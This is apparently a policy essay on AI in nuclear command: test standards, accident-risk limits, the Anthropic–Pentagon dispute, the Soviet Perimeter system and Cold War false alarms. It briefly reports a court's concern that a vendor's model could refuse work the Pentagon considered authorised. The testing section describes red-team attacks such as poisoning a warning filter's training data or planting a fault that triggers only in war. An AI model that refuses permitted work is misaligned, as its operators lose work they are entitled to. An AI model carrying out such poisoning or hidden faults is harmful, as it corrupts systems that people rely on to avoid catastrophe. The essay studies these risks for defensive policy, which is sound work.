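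Campaigning for a treaty may take attention away from other work on AI risks. Ruhl reports that few people study strategic risks such as automation bias and that they receive little money. If the same diplomats, researchers and donors could support either a treaty or a test standard, pursuing the treaty would leave less time and money for the standard, even if the treaty itself did no harm. But the two efforts may not compete for the same people and money, because a simple demand like "no machine launch" might attract some that a test standard never would.

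A supporter of a narrow ban therefore has to answer only the arguments about states' plans and about attention. The other arguments target broader bans, and they are hard to combine with the one about states' plans, because if no state wants machine launch, states should lose little by forbidding it.

### Lin's principles and a filter for missile warning

Shaping adoption is easier to judge with an example, such as a machine-learning filter for missile warning. Satellites and radars produce more returns than people can examine, so the filter scores each return by how much it resembles a missile, shows the high-scoring ones to an analyst and discards the rest. The filter has no connection to launch authority, so a ban on machine launch would not affect it, but a ban on AI in decision support would forbid it.

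Lin offers policymakers five principles for deciding about such a system:

- Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command. Lin prefers the phrase "meaningful human control" to "in the loop", because it makes people ask what the human contributes.
- The risks of AI depend on a state's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
- States are very unlikely to agree on limits to nuclear uses of AI, because rivals could not verify them.
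- Each state can reduce the risks from its own AI by restraint in where it deploys it.
- AI can strengthen human control in some uses, such as deciding who gets access to weapons.

The principle about posture matters a great deal for the filter because a false missile track is most dangerous to a state that relies on launch on warning. Lin observes that a state without silo-based missiles would face less risk from a false warning, though he takes no position on giving them up. Rautenbach does, and he would rather lengthen the time for decision than rely on better software, since extra minutes help no matter what mistake the filter makes. As a fallback, he likes a proposal by Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, to keep missiles off alert in calm periods. Rautenbach cites a study in which half of all false alarms occurred when tension was low.

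But he also judged in 2022 that changes to posture had "incredibly low" tractability, given the war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan. So the reform he thought most effective fails the test he used against a complete ban on AI.

As a guide to restraint at home, Lin names six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to the filter and to a more ambitious system that combines all sensor data and judges whether an attack is under way. Lin did not make the judgements in the table himself.

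| Condition | Filter for sensor returns | AI that judges whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | No | No |
| Companies pursue something similar | Partly, in software that recognises objects | No |
| People have time to review the output | Very little | Very little |
| Engineers can check the output against known facts | Yes, for recorded launches | Hardly, because a rival's intent is not in the data |
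| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, if older software runs beside it | Yes, if staff keep practising the assessment |
| Something independent can catch a failure | Yes, if a different kind of sensor must agree | Only if people have information from outside the sensors |

An incident from November 1979 bears on the last condition, though Lin uses it separately to show how AI could raise nuclear risk. Someone had loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would produce in an attack. Lin argues that an AI judging the data alone would almost certainly have reported a real attack, and that only someone who could look beyond the data could tell it was false. The filter would also have passed the tape's missiles to the analyst. That is tolerable if the analyst can then check with a radar station, but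 dangerous if everyone downstream is relying on the filter's output.

The filter meets perhaps half of the conditions, and two of those depend on design choices that engineers could reverse to save money. Lin says that the conditions have no common scale and that policymakers should look at how many a proposal meets. Officials can use that count to rank proposals, but not to decide when to refuse one.

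### Testing before deployment

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes a standard set of tests for three weaknesses in AI used in NC3 and warhead maintenance.

One is false output. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently presents something untrue, using data close to what it would process in service, which may require classified data. For the filter, they could replay recorded missile tests and space launches, add harmless sources of heat, and count both false detections and missed missiles.

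The author also wants to test how people work with the system when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. A tester could give a night crew weeks of correct alerts from the filter, then a false one, and record who catches it. This would measure automation bias in the people who will use the system.

In the remaining tests, evaluators would attack the filter as an adversary might, for instance by corrupting its training data so that it ignores one type of missile, or by designing a signal to fool it. An ordinary accuracy test would miss a fault that an enemy had planted to appear only in war.

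Five bodies would write the framework: the Pentagon's offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy, STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply it with STRATCOM. The author also wants DARPA and the CDAO to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defense and energy departments approve requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. That would bring AI specialists into these decisions while designs are still cheap to change.

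One weakness of the arrangement is that STRATCOM would help write and run the tests, then use the systems that pass. Outside reviewers, such as those who conduct a fail-safe review, could correct for this. The proposal also doesn't set a failing score. Without one, an evaluator can find that the filter reports two nonexistent missiles a year and leave the buyer to decide that this is acceptable.

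### A limit on accidents

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose such a number. Alice Saltini, who had called for a moratorium the year before, wrote the paper with Yanliang Pan, a colleague at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They drew on the regulation of civil nuclear power.

American regulators once relied mainly on lists of safety features that every reactor had to have. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study began to replace this with calculation. It traced the sequences of failures that could end in an accident and estimated how likely each was. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a measurable goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission explains such performance-based rules with the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000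 feet but may use either a ripcord or an automatic device, as the manufacturer chooses.

Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to commit to a similar goal: AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and the chance of an accidental launch should stay below a limit such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They see "human in the loop" as a rule about one component, like a rule requiring a ripcord. They argue that it does not assure the safety of the whole system, and they think it creates a false sense of security. They make the same criticism of rules that exclude certain types of advanced AI.

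To check a system against the limit, an analyst draws an event tree. It starts with an error and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. For a filter that reports a missile where there is none, the calculation could be

accidental launches per year = *f* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃

Here *f* is the number of false missiles per year, *q*₁ is the chance that the other sensors fail to correct one, *q*₂ is the chance that the operators then miss it, and *q*₃ is the chance that the leader then orders a strike. Suppose the filter reports one false missile a year and the three chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100. The result is 1 in 10,000,000, so this one kind of error would use up the entire limit. The analyst has to add the results for every other kind of error, and if the total is too high, the state must improve a safeguard or remove the AI.

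This method partly answers the reliability argument for a ban. As a rule, *n* tests without a failure support a failure rate of about 3/*n*. Testers would therefore need about 30 million realistic trials to show directly that a false missile leads to a launch only once in ten million cases. If they can test each safeguard separately, they need about 3,000 trials for the sensors and 300 each for the operators and the leader.

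The saving depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the operators check a suspicious track on a display that the same filter produced, they may miss the error half the time. Then *q*₂ is 1 in 2 and the yearly risk is 5 in a million, fifty times the limit. The main attraction of a performance standard is that an engineer who had to meet the limit would give the operators the raw sensor data even if no rule required it.

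The last factor in the calculation is the hardest to justify, because nobody can put a president through 300 realistic nuclear crises. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human behaviour, organisations and safety culture poorly, so they would keep some fixed rules and several layers of safeguards. Their goal of no added risk also requires an estimate of the risk without AI, which is about as hard to make. They accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the effort would be worthwhile even then, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

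Organisations can sometimes reduce a risk they cannot calculate. Rautenbach's example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme of quality checks across a submarine's whole life. Between 1915 and 1963, the United States lost a submarine to causes other than combat about once every three years. It began the programme in 1963 and, when Rautenbach wrote, had not lost any submarine the programme had certified. He would pair such discipline with training in what a system cannot do, so that operators keep a healthy doubt about it. The analogy is encouraging but imperfect, because submarines go to sea all the time and their faults show up, whereas a warning crew may serve for decades without seeing the event its equipment is meant to detect.

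### Talks between rivals

Tests and limits at home do nothing to reassure a rival. One way to reassure it is through Track II dialogues, in which experts from outside government meet to work out what their governments might accept. These talks can lead to confidence-building measures. A paper from the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) proposed standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI, though it called such measures no panacea. Paul Scharre, who later argued against any AI in nuclear command, co-wrote the paper. SIPRI (2025) also presented confidence-building measures as a way forward while global talks on military AI are deadlocked.

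American and Chinese experts could agree on what counts as a warning filter, tell each other that a second kind of sensor must confirm the filter's alerts, and describe the kinds of mistakes they have seen in tests. They could not share much more, because a state that described exactly how its filter recognises a missile would show its rival how to hide one.

Founders Pledge claims some success with this approach. In its *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner, who runs its research team, writes that the organisation funded US–China dialogues on AI that preceded Biden and Xi's commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls the commitment the product of years of "patient, often boring work". The timing is consistent with this, but does not show that the talks caused the commitment, and Lerner is describing a project his own organisation funded.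 The commitment is the best-known achievement credited to the dialogues, and it covers the launch decision, which is the subject of the narrow ban, but not the filter. Saltini and Pan want Washington and Beijing to build on it by agreeing on numerical safety goals, and then to bring in the other permanent members of the UN Security Council and the members of the NPT.

### What a supplier can refuse

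An AI company can try to shape military use through its terms of sale. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried this while negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted assurances against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, the weapons condition covered both nuclear and conventional arms used without human involvement. Such a term would have contractually banned the launch of nuclear weapons by machines alone.

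Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* describes a December 2025 conversation between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a company spokesperson called this "patently false" and said Anthropic had agreed to the use of Claude in missile defence. Whichever account is right, no military will accept a warning or defence system that might need a vendor's permission with minutes left, so a supplier has to settle its limits before the system goes into service.

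Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said no company would dictate terms for operational decisions. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. But the military could not drop Claude immediately. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that defense leaders had realised how indispensable the company was. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* noted in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

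Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority concluded that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make the model refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised.

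Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the administration had urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

Even a complete victory would protect Anthropic from punishment but give it no control over what the military does. The company had leverage only while the Pentagon had no ready substitute. If the September ruling stands, a safeguard that a company builds into its model can be a reason to exclude that company.

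Anthropic's conditions would not have stopped the warning filter, because the filter does not fire weapons. The maker of such a filter could still demand that the military keep the raw data, have an analyst see every alert and repeat the tests after each update. But a government that disliked those terms could buy from another company, so the terms would hold only if every capable supplier insisted on them. Safeguards that the government writes into a contract are more reliable, as long as the officials in charge want them. A single company's refusal is probably the weakest of these options, though it did force a public argument about human control, which a technical standard would not have done.

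### Objections and replies

A test standard can make AI in nuclear command look respectable. Once an official can say that the filter passed, people stop asking whether to have a filter at all. Lin, for example, recommends low-stakes uses partly because they allow for "gradual learning and improvement before tackling higher-stakes scenarios". To someone who wants AI kept out of high-stakes uses, this looks like a gradual move towards them. Each safe step trains staff, creates suppliers and builds a good record to cite in favour of the next step.

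Rautenbach replies that integration is coming anyway, so refusing to set standards would only mean adoption without them. This is persuasive for early warning, where rule-based AI is already in use, but less so for strike planning with language models, where governments still have a choice. Predicting that adoption is inevitable can also help bring it about. Saltini and Pan's reply is stronger because their standard requires a state to remove an AI system that pushes the risk over the limit. A standard legitimizes only the systems it approves, so the objection succeeds against any framework that no system can fail, and it weakens each time evaluators reject a system that a commander wanted.

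Shaping also has no clear point of failure, whereas a state that lets a computer launch a missile has broken a ban. Experts can meet for ten years without changing a single system, and their funders can still say that trust takes time. Lin makes a related point about the 2023 American declaration on military AI, which is hard to violate because it relies on words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" and leaves each state to decide what they mean.

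A numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch would be a poor test of shaping, because nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Ten years without an accidental launch would be almost certain at that level, and very likely even if the true risk were a thousand times higher. Advocates of shaping would do better to name observable failures in advance. They could say that shaping has failed if the Pentagon fields a warning filter before publishing a test framework, if evaluators never reject or delay a system, or if operators come to see only the filter's output. Outsiders could observe the first failure, and a congressional committee with access to classified programmes could check for the other two.

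## Whether any state would want a machine to launch

Many critics of a ban on machine launch say it would forbid something no state wants. They are probably right that no state wants a computer to start a war in peacetime. Their claim is weaker for a state that expects an attack to kill its leaders, or that wants its threats to look irrevocable.

### Why leaders would keep the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) presents the critics' case at length. It responds to research such as a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. Such results matter only if a leader consults a model about a strike or has already handed it the decision, and the article argues that no leader would do either.

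Some of its reasons are technical. An enemy could manipulate the data that an AI system receives, and developers have found it very hard to make models resist this. There is also no data from nuclear wars to train on, as Scharre also pointed out. Both problems are reasons not to rely on software that has to judge whether to start a war, but they apply less to a simple trigger. A rule such as "launch if nuclear weapons explode on our territory and the capital does not answer" needs no training data.

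The political reasons are stronger. Leaders tend to be confident in their own judgement, and an American president would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. An elected leader who proposed this could expect a public outcry, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily on human control in 2024 because neither would have considered anything else.

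Armed forces also have little use for AI in this role. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about the military's priorities, although a secret launch system would be unlikely to appear in a published request.

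The argument's weak point is its assumption that automation means surrendering the decision. A leader who sets up an automatic response has made the decision in advance, perhaps because he expects to be dead when the time comes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a regime might also automate its nuclear forces because it fears a coup and wants a few trusted people to be able to control them. An autocrat's reluctance to share power could therefore lead him to automate, since he would depend on fewer officers who might turn against him.

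### What Perimeter did, and what it left to an officer

The Soviet Union came closer to machine launch than any other state is known to have come. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it from published accounts and interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. The Soviet command would switch the system on during a crisis.
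2. Sensors would watch for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected an explosion, the system would check its communications with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, which accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. This bypassed the normal chain of command.
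5. The officers would launch communication rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

Perimeter thus automated the transfer of authority but left the final step to a person. That person would have known little more than the system's report that nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with Moscow had been lost, and he would presumably have had few ways to check either.

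Former officials disagree about how far the project went. Some said the Soviet Union investigated and possibly developed a dead hand but never put it into service. Horowitz and colleagues note that these officials may have meant a fully automatic version. Several other sources confirm that a system was active but are ambiguous about how much of it was automatic. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) treat Perimeter as a semi-autonomous system that the Soviet Union developed, and say it may still be active in some form.

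Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter, so the system could not deter the United States. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders instead. A leader who received an ambiguous warning of attack would feel pressure to launch his missiles before he lost them. If he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the danger of a launch on a false alarm, while shortening the path to launch once someone had switched it on.

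As most accounts describe it, Perimeter would comply with a ban on machine launch, because an officer took the final step. This gives both sides some support. A state with a strong motive for full automation seems to have kept a human anyway, as AI Frontiers would predict. But it automated every step before his, and removing him would have taken little engineering compared with building the rest.

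### The proposal for an American dead hand

At least two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want something similar. They argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and have since returned to the argument there. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) set out the reasoning in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to an attack. A fast enough strike might cripple the American command system before the president could order retaliation, and an enemy who believed this would be more tempted to strike. An automated response would remove that temptation by making retaliation certain.

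One reply is that machines misread situations that people can interpret correctly. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, in War on the Rocks, used the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a malfunction, partly because it showed suspiciously few missiles. This is a serious objection to a system that fires on warning, but it applies less to one that waits for explosions, as Perimeter did, since a false satellite alarm would not have triggered it. However, a system that waits has to survive the attack, and an American version designed around short warning times might not be able to wait.

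Hackers could also try to set the system off, or disable it without anyone knowing that retaliation was no longer guaranteed. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think that AI can make nuclear deterrence more stable, share a moral objection to such a system. They wrote in 2021 that accountable humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

There are also other ways to solve the problem that the proposal addresses. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to other people in various circumstances, so a computer need not make the choice if a president dies. AI Frontiers raises the same concern about time but proposes regulating hypersonic weapons instead.

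Together these replies make a good case against an American dead hand, but they are less persuasive for a state whose weapons and command links might not survive a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to tolerate more automation because they have more to lose from a failure to retaliate. A state confident of retaliating gains little from extra speed and still bears the risk of an accident. ChinaTalk's summary of its discussion makes the same distinction, saying that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

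This is a prediction about incentives, and Perimeter is its main historical support. Insecurity in this sense depends little on the size of an arsenal. Soviet leaders had thousands of warheads and still worried that nobody would survive to order their use.

### Weapons that travel without a crew

With Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo formerly known as Status-6, Russia has accepted less human control over the weapon itself. President Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018 and presented it as a response to American missile defences. It is nuclear-powered, has intercontinental range, and is meant for use against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the systems Russia is developing.

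It is unclear how much of Poseidon's operation would be autonomous. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to take a simple and fairly direct route, since simple systems are more reliable. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. If a person orders the launch and sets the target, Poseidon does not involve a machine deciding to launch any more than a ballistic missile does.

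It is much slower, however. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and governments might agree to stop the war before it arrived. Russia could call it back only if it can send the torpedo new instructions, which an enemy might be able to interfere with.

A state that sent an uncrewed bomber on patrol could lose control of its nuclear weapons before anyone had decided to use them. An American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011, and a similar loss would be far more serious with a nuclear weapon aboard. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Uncrewed bombers are attractive because they could stay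 in the air longer, where they are harder to destroy in a surprise attack. B-2 crews have flown for at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have already stayed up for 80.

Some former American officials would leave room for automation after the first nuclear strike. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that a president might one day approve an overall attack option and let autonomous systems already in the region strike their targets without separate approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, and he was looking about 30 years ahead. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, insisted that a human must make the initial decision but expected delegation after that. He would still accept a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because he thinks they might add little military value.

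These remarks matter for the wording of a ban. If the ban requires a human decision for each weapon, it forbids automated launches that a nuclear-armed state might later want. If it lets one human decision cover a whole campaign, a computer could choose when to fire every weapon after the first.

### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was defensive. Schwartz and Horowitz examine a more aggressive use, in which a state automates its launch decision so that others will believe its threats.

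A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide and the target expects the leader to back down. The usual comparison is with a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Automated launch could have the same effect because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as the political scientist Dan Reiter puts it in a line quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz.

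In simplified form, the target gives in when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance it assigns to a nuclear strike, *L* is the loss it would suffer and *G* is what it gains by resisting. For a nuclear strike *L* is enormous, so even a small rise in *p* can change the decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on three British samples. Respondents read that Russia, still under Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected the NATO action. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

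| | Public, first study | Public, second study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 members |
| Versions read | One per person | One per person, with milder wording | Both, in random order, with milder wording |
| Perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher with automation (*p* < .001) | Significantly higher | About 39 percent in both versions |
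| Support for NATO action | Lower (*p* < .05) | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower (*p* ≈ .02) |
| Perceived chance of an accidental strike | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

In the table, *p* has its statistical meaning: the probability of a difference at least that large if automation had no effect.

The public found the automated threat more believable in both studies. Members of Parliament did not, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive backing down from such an unusual threat. No one has tested either explanation directly, and the 9-point difference in a sample of 117 amounts to about ten people. Their August article in War on the Rocks is less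 careful than their paper, stating without qualification that automated threats were more credible, which is true only of the public samples.

Automating a nuclear threat may also matter less than making it explicit. Schwartz and Horowitz included a milder version in which Putin warned NATO without explicitly mentioning nuclear use. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under his own control raised members' opposition to NATO action by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added only 0.18 points (*p* ≈ .04). Putin could thus get about two-thirds of the total effect without giving up any control.

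The experiment was also limited to a survey about one imaginary crisis, and few members of Parliament are nuclear experts or would make the decision themselves. It measured how targets react, so it shows that automation might benefit the state that adopts it, but not whether a leader would accept the risk to his own country. The 13-point rise in the perceived danger of an accident may frighten the target, but it should also frighten the leader who owns the system.

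### The incentive to bluff

Respondents knew that the automated system was on because intelligence agencies had told them, but a real target would have to decide whether to believe it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that because automation is a property of software, a state may be unable to show a rival that it has given up control. It would then resemble a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot show it to the other driver, and so loses control of the car without gaining anything.

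The opposite course is to claim to have automated while keeping control. Let *c* be the chance that the target thinks the claim is true, *a* the chance that an active system would fire, and *h* the chance that a human leader would. The target's estimate of the danger is then

*p* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose, for illustration, that the target thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a human leader would fire and a 90 percent chance that an active machine would. Even if it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the state is lying about having an active machine, its estimate of the chance of firing rises from 2 percent to almost 11 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly say that the claim of an active machine need only seem possible. A state could make the claim more believable with a test or with public and private statements, or it could stay deliberately vague and let others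 worry.

A bluff therefore offers much of the benefit of automation without the danger of an accidental launch. It fails if the target crosses the line and nothing happens, which would weaken the next threat. It could also provoke a rival into actually automating its own forces. Because lying is easier than building the system, rivals have reason to discount all such claims, even true ones. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept quiet about the system it had. A state's announcements about automation are thus a poor guide to what it has installed, which complicates checking compliance with a ban.

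### What a ban would be worth in each case

If no state wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons, a ban would be easy to sign and would do little except guard against a state later changing its mind. AI Frontiers dismisses such "purely symbolic measures" and favors limits on hypersonic weapons instead.

If some states do want a machine to launch, the ban matters most for those that fear losing their leaders in a first strike or hope to coerce their neighbours. Russia has both motives. It inherited Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, and unlike the other four nuclear-armed members of the NPT, it has made no public commitment to human control. Such states would give up more by signing than the United States would, so they would be the hardest to persuade.

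The evidence falls somewhere between these two cases. No government is known to want a computer to start a nuclear war, but one government built, or nearly built, a system that would retaliate with very little human judgement. A ban could also discourage bluffing, because a signatory could not claim to have an automated launch system without admitting a breach, though this might not deter a government that had just invaded Estonia.

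However, a ban that only required an officer at the last step would not cover a system like Perimeter. It would also have to specify what that officer must know, what he can check for himself and whether he is free to refuse.

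## Whether the danger lies in the launch decision or in the information behind it

A ban on machine launch guarantees that a person makes the decision, but that person could still act on a false warning. How much the ban could achieve therefore depends on whether a mistaken launch is more likely to result from the decision itself or from the information behind it, and the Cold War's false alarms are the best evidence on that question.

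### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian warning headquarters, showed a large Soviet missile attack. A technician had loaded the training tape that Lin uses as an example, and the system sent the exercise across the nuclear command network as if it were real, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But neither the radar sites nor the satellites, which could detect a Soviet launch almost anywhere on Earth, reported any missiles, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. Leaders took six minutes to decide against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Some staff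 had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

On 3 June 1980 the command posts received another warning, and crews again prepared missiles and bombers. This time the number of incoming missiles on the screens went from 2 to 0 to 200, and The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* reports that this pattern revealed the alarm was false. A computer chip had failed. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. In later testimony, GAO (1985) also blamed lax test procedures.

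Accounts differ on which false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979 and says he was about to phone Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980 and says the warning was of 2,200 missiles. Whichever date is right, the false warning came from a computer error and nearly reached the president.

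The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov's console showed five American missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile, and that the alert carried the system's highest confidence level. In the usual telling, Petrov had no second sensor to check the alert against. He reported a malfunction. He had noticed how few missiles the alert showed, and he knew that the satellite system was new and might well be faulty, as Scharre pointed out in the January 2025 debate (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025).

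In all three cases the information was wrong, and people kept the error from going further. A ban on machine launch would not have prevented any of these alarms. But if either country had authorized a computer to fire on warning, each alarm could have started a war, and a ban would have mattered a great deal. If leaders will never delegate that authority, as many critics of a ban argue, most of the remaining danger lies in the information.

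The people who caught these errors relied on readings from other sensors, an absurd run of numbers, or their own knowledge of how an attack ought to look. Some uses of AI could remove such evidence. Software that merges every sensor into one picture might hide a disagreement between the radars and the computer, and software that smooths out erratic data might have turned 2, 0 and 200 into a steady, believable number.

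After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown conceded in a memo to Carter, which Time later reported, that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead. But he said there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. That may have been true, but his assurance does not cover a wrong warning that looks perfectly clear, and AI developers are trying to make warnings clearer.

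The record is also biased. Historians can study these alarms because people caught them, so the cases show that human judgement can work but not how often it would work.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias would make a false warning harder to catch. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias in about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each and the aircraft's features partly or entirely obscured.

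After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in training. A control group received no suggestion.

Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Willingness to follow AI seems to rise with a little familiarity and then fall with more. People who had got every practice round right also changed their answers less often after AI advice, 18 percent of the time compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right.

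People followed a human analyst more often than an algorithm when the adviser had been extensively tested, and followed the algorithm more often only when the adviser was still in training.

These rates count every change of answer, including the changes from wrong to right that an adviser is meant to produce, so they don't show how much of the reliance was excessive. Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring that with a comparison among people who had done badly during practice. They compared helpful changes made on correct advice with harmful changes made on incorrect advice, and the helpful share rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as people's background in AI increased. But few participants had much background. The average score on the scale was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, so the figure of 16 percent comes from a part of the fitted curve based on few participants.

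Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for trained officers, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. This is plausible for a quick visual judgement, but less convincing for a warning crew that has drilled together for years and has procedures for checking an alert.

The experiment might also understate the problem. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but an operator with a filtered display sees the machine's answer first. Participants also had only ten rounds with the adviser, while Scharre worries about a system that has been right for years. Still, the results suggest that crews may rely on AI more sensibly if they know how it fails and can still do the task without it.

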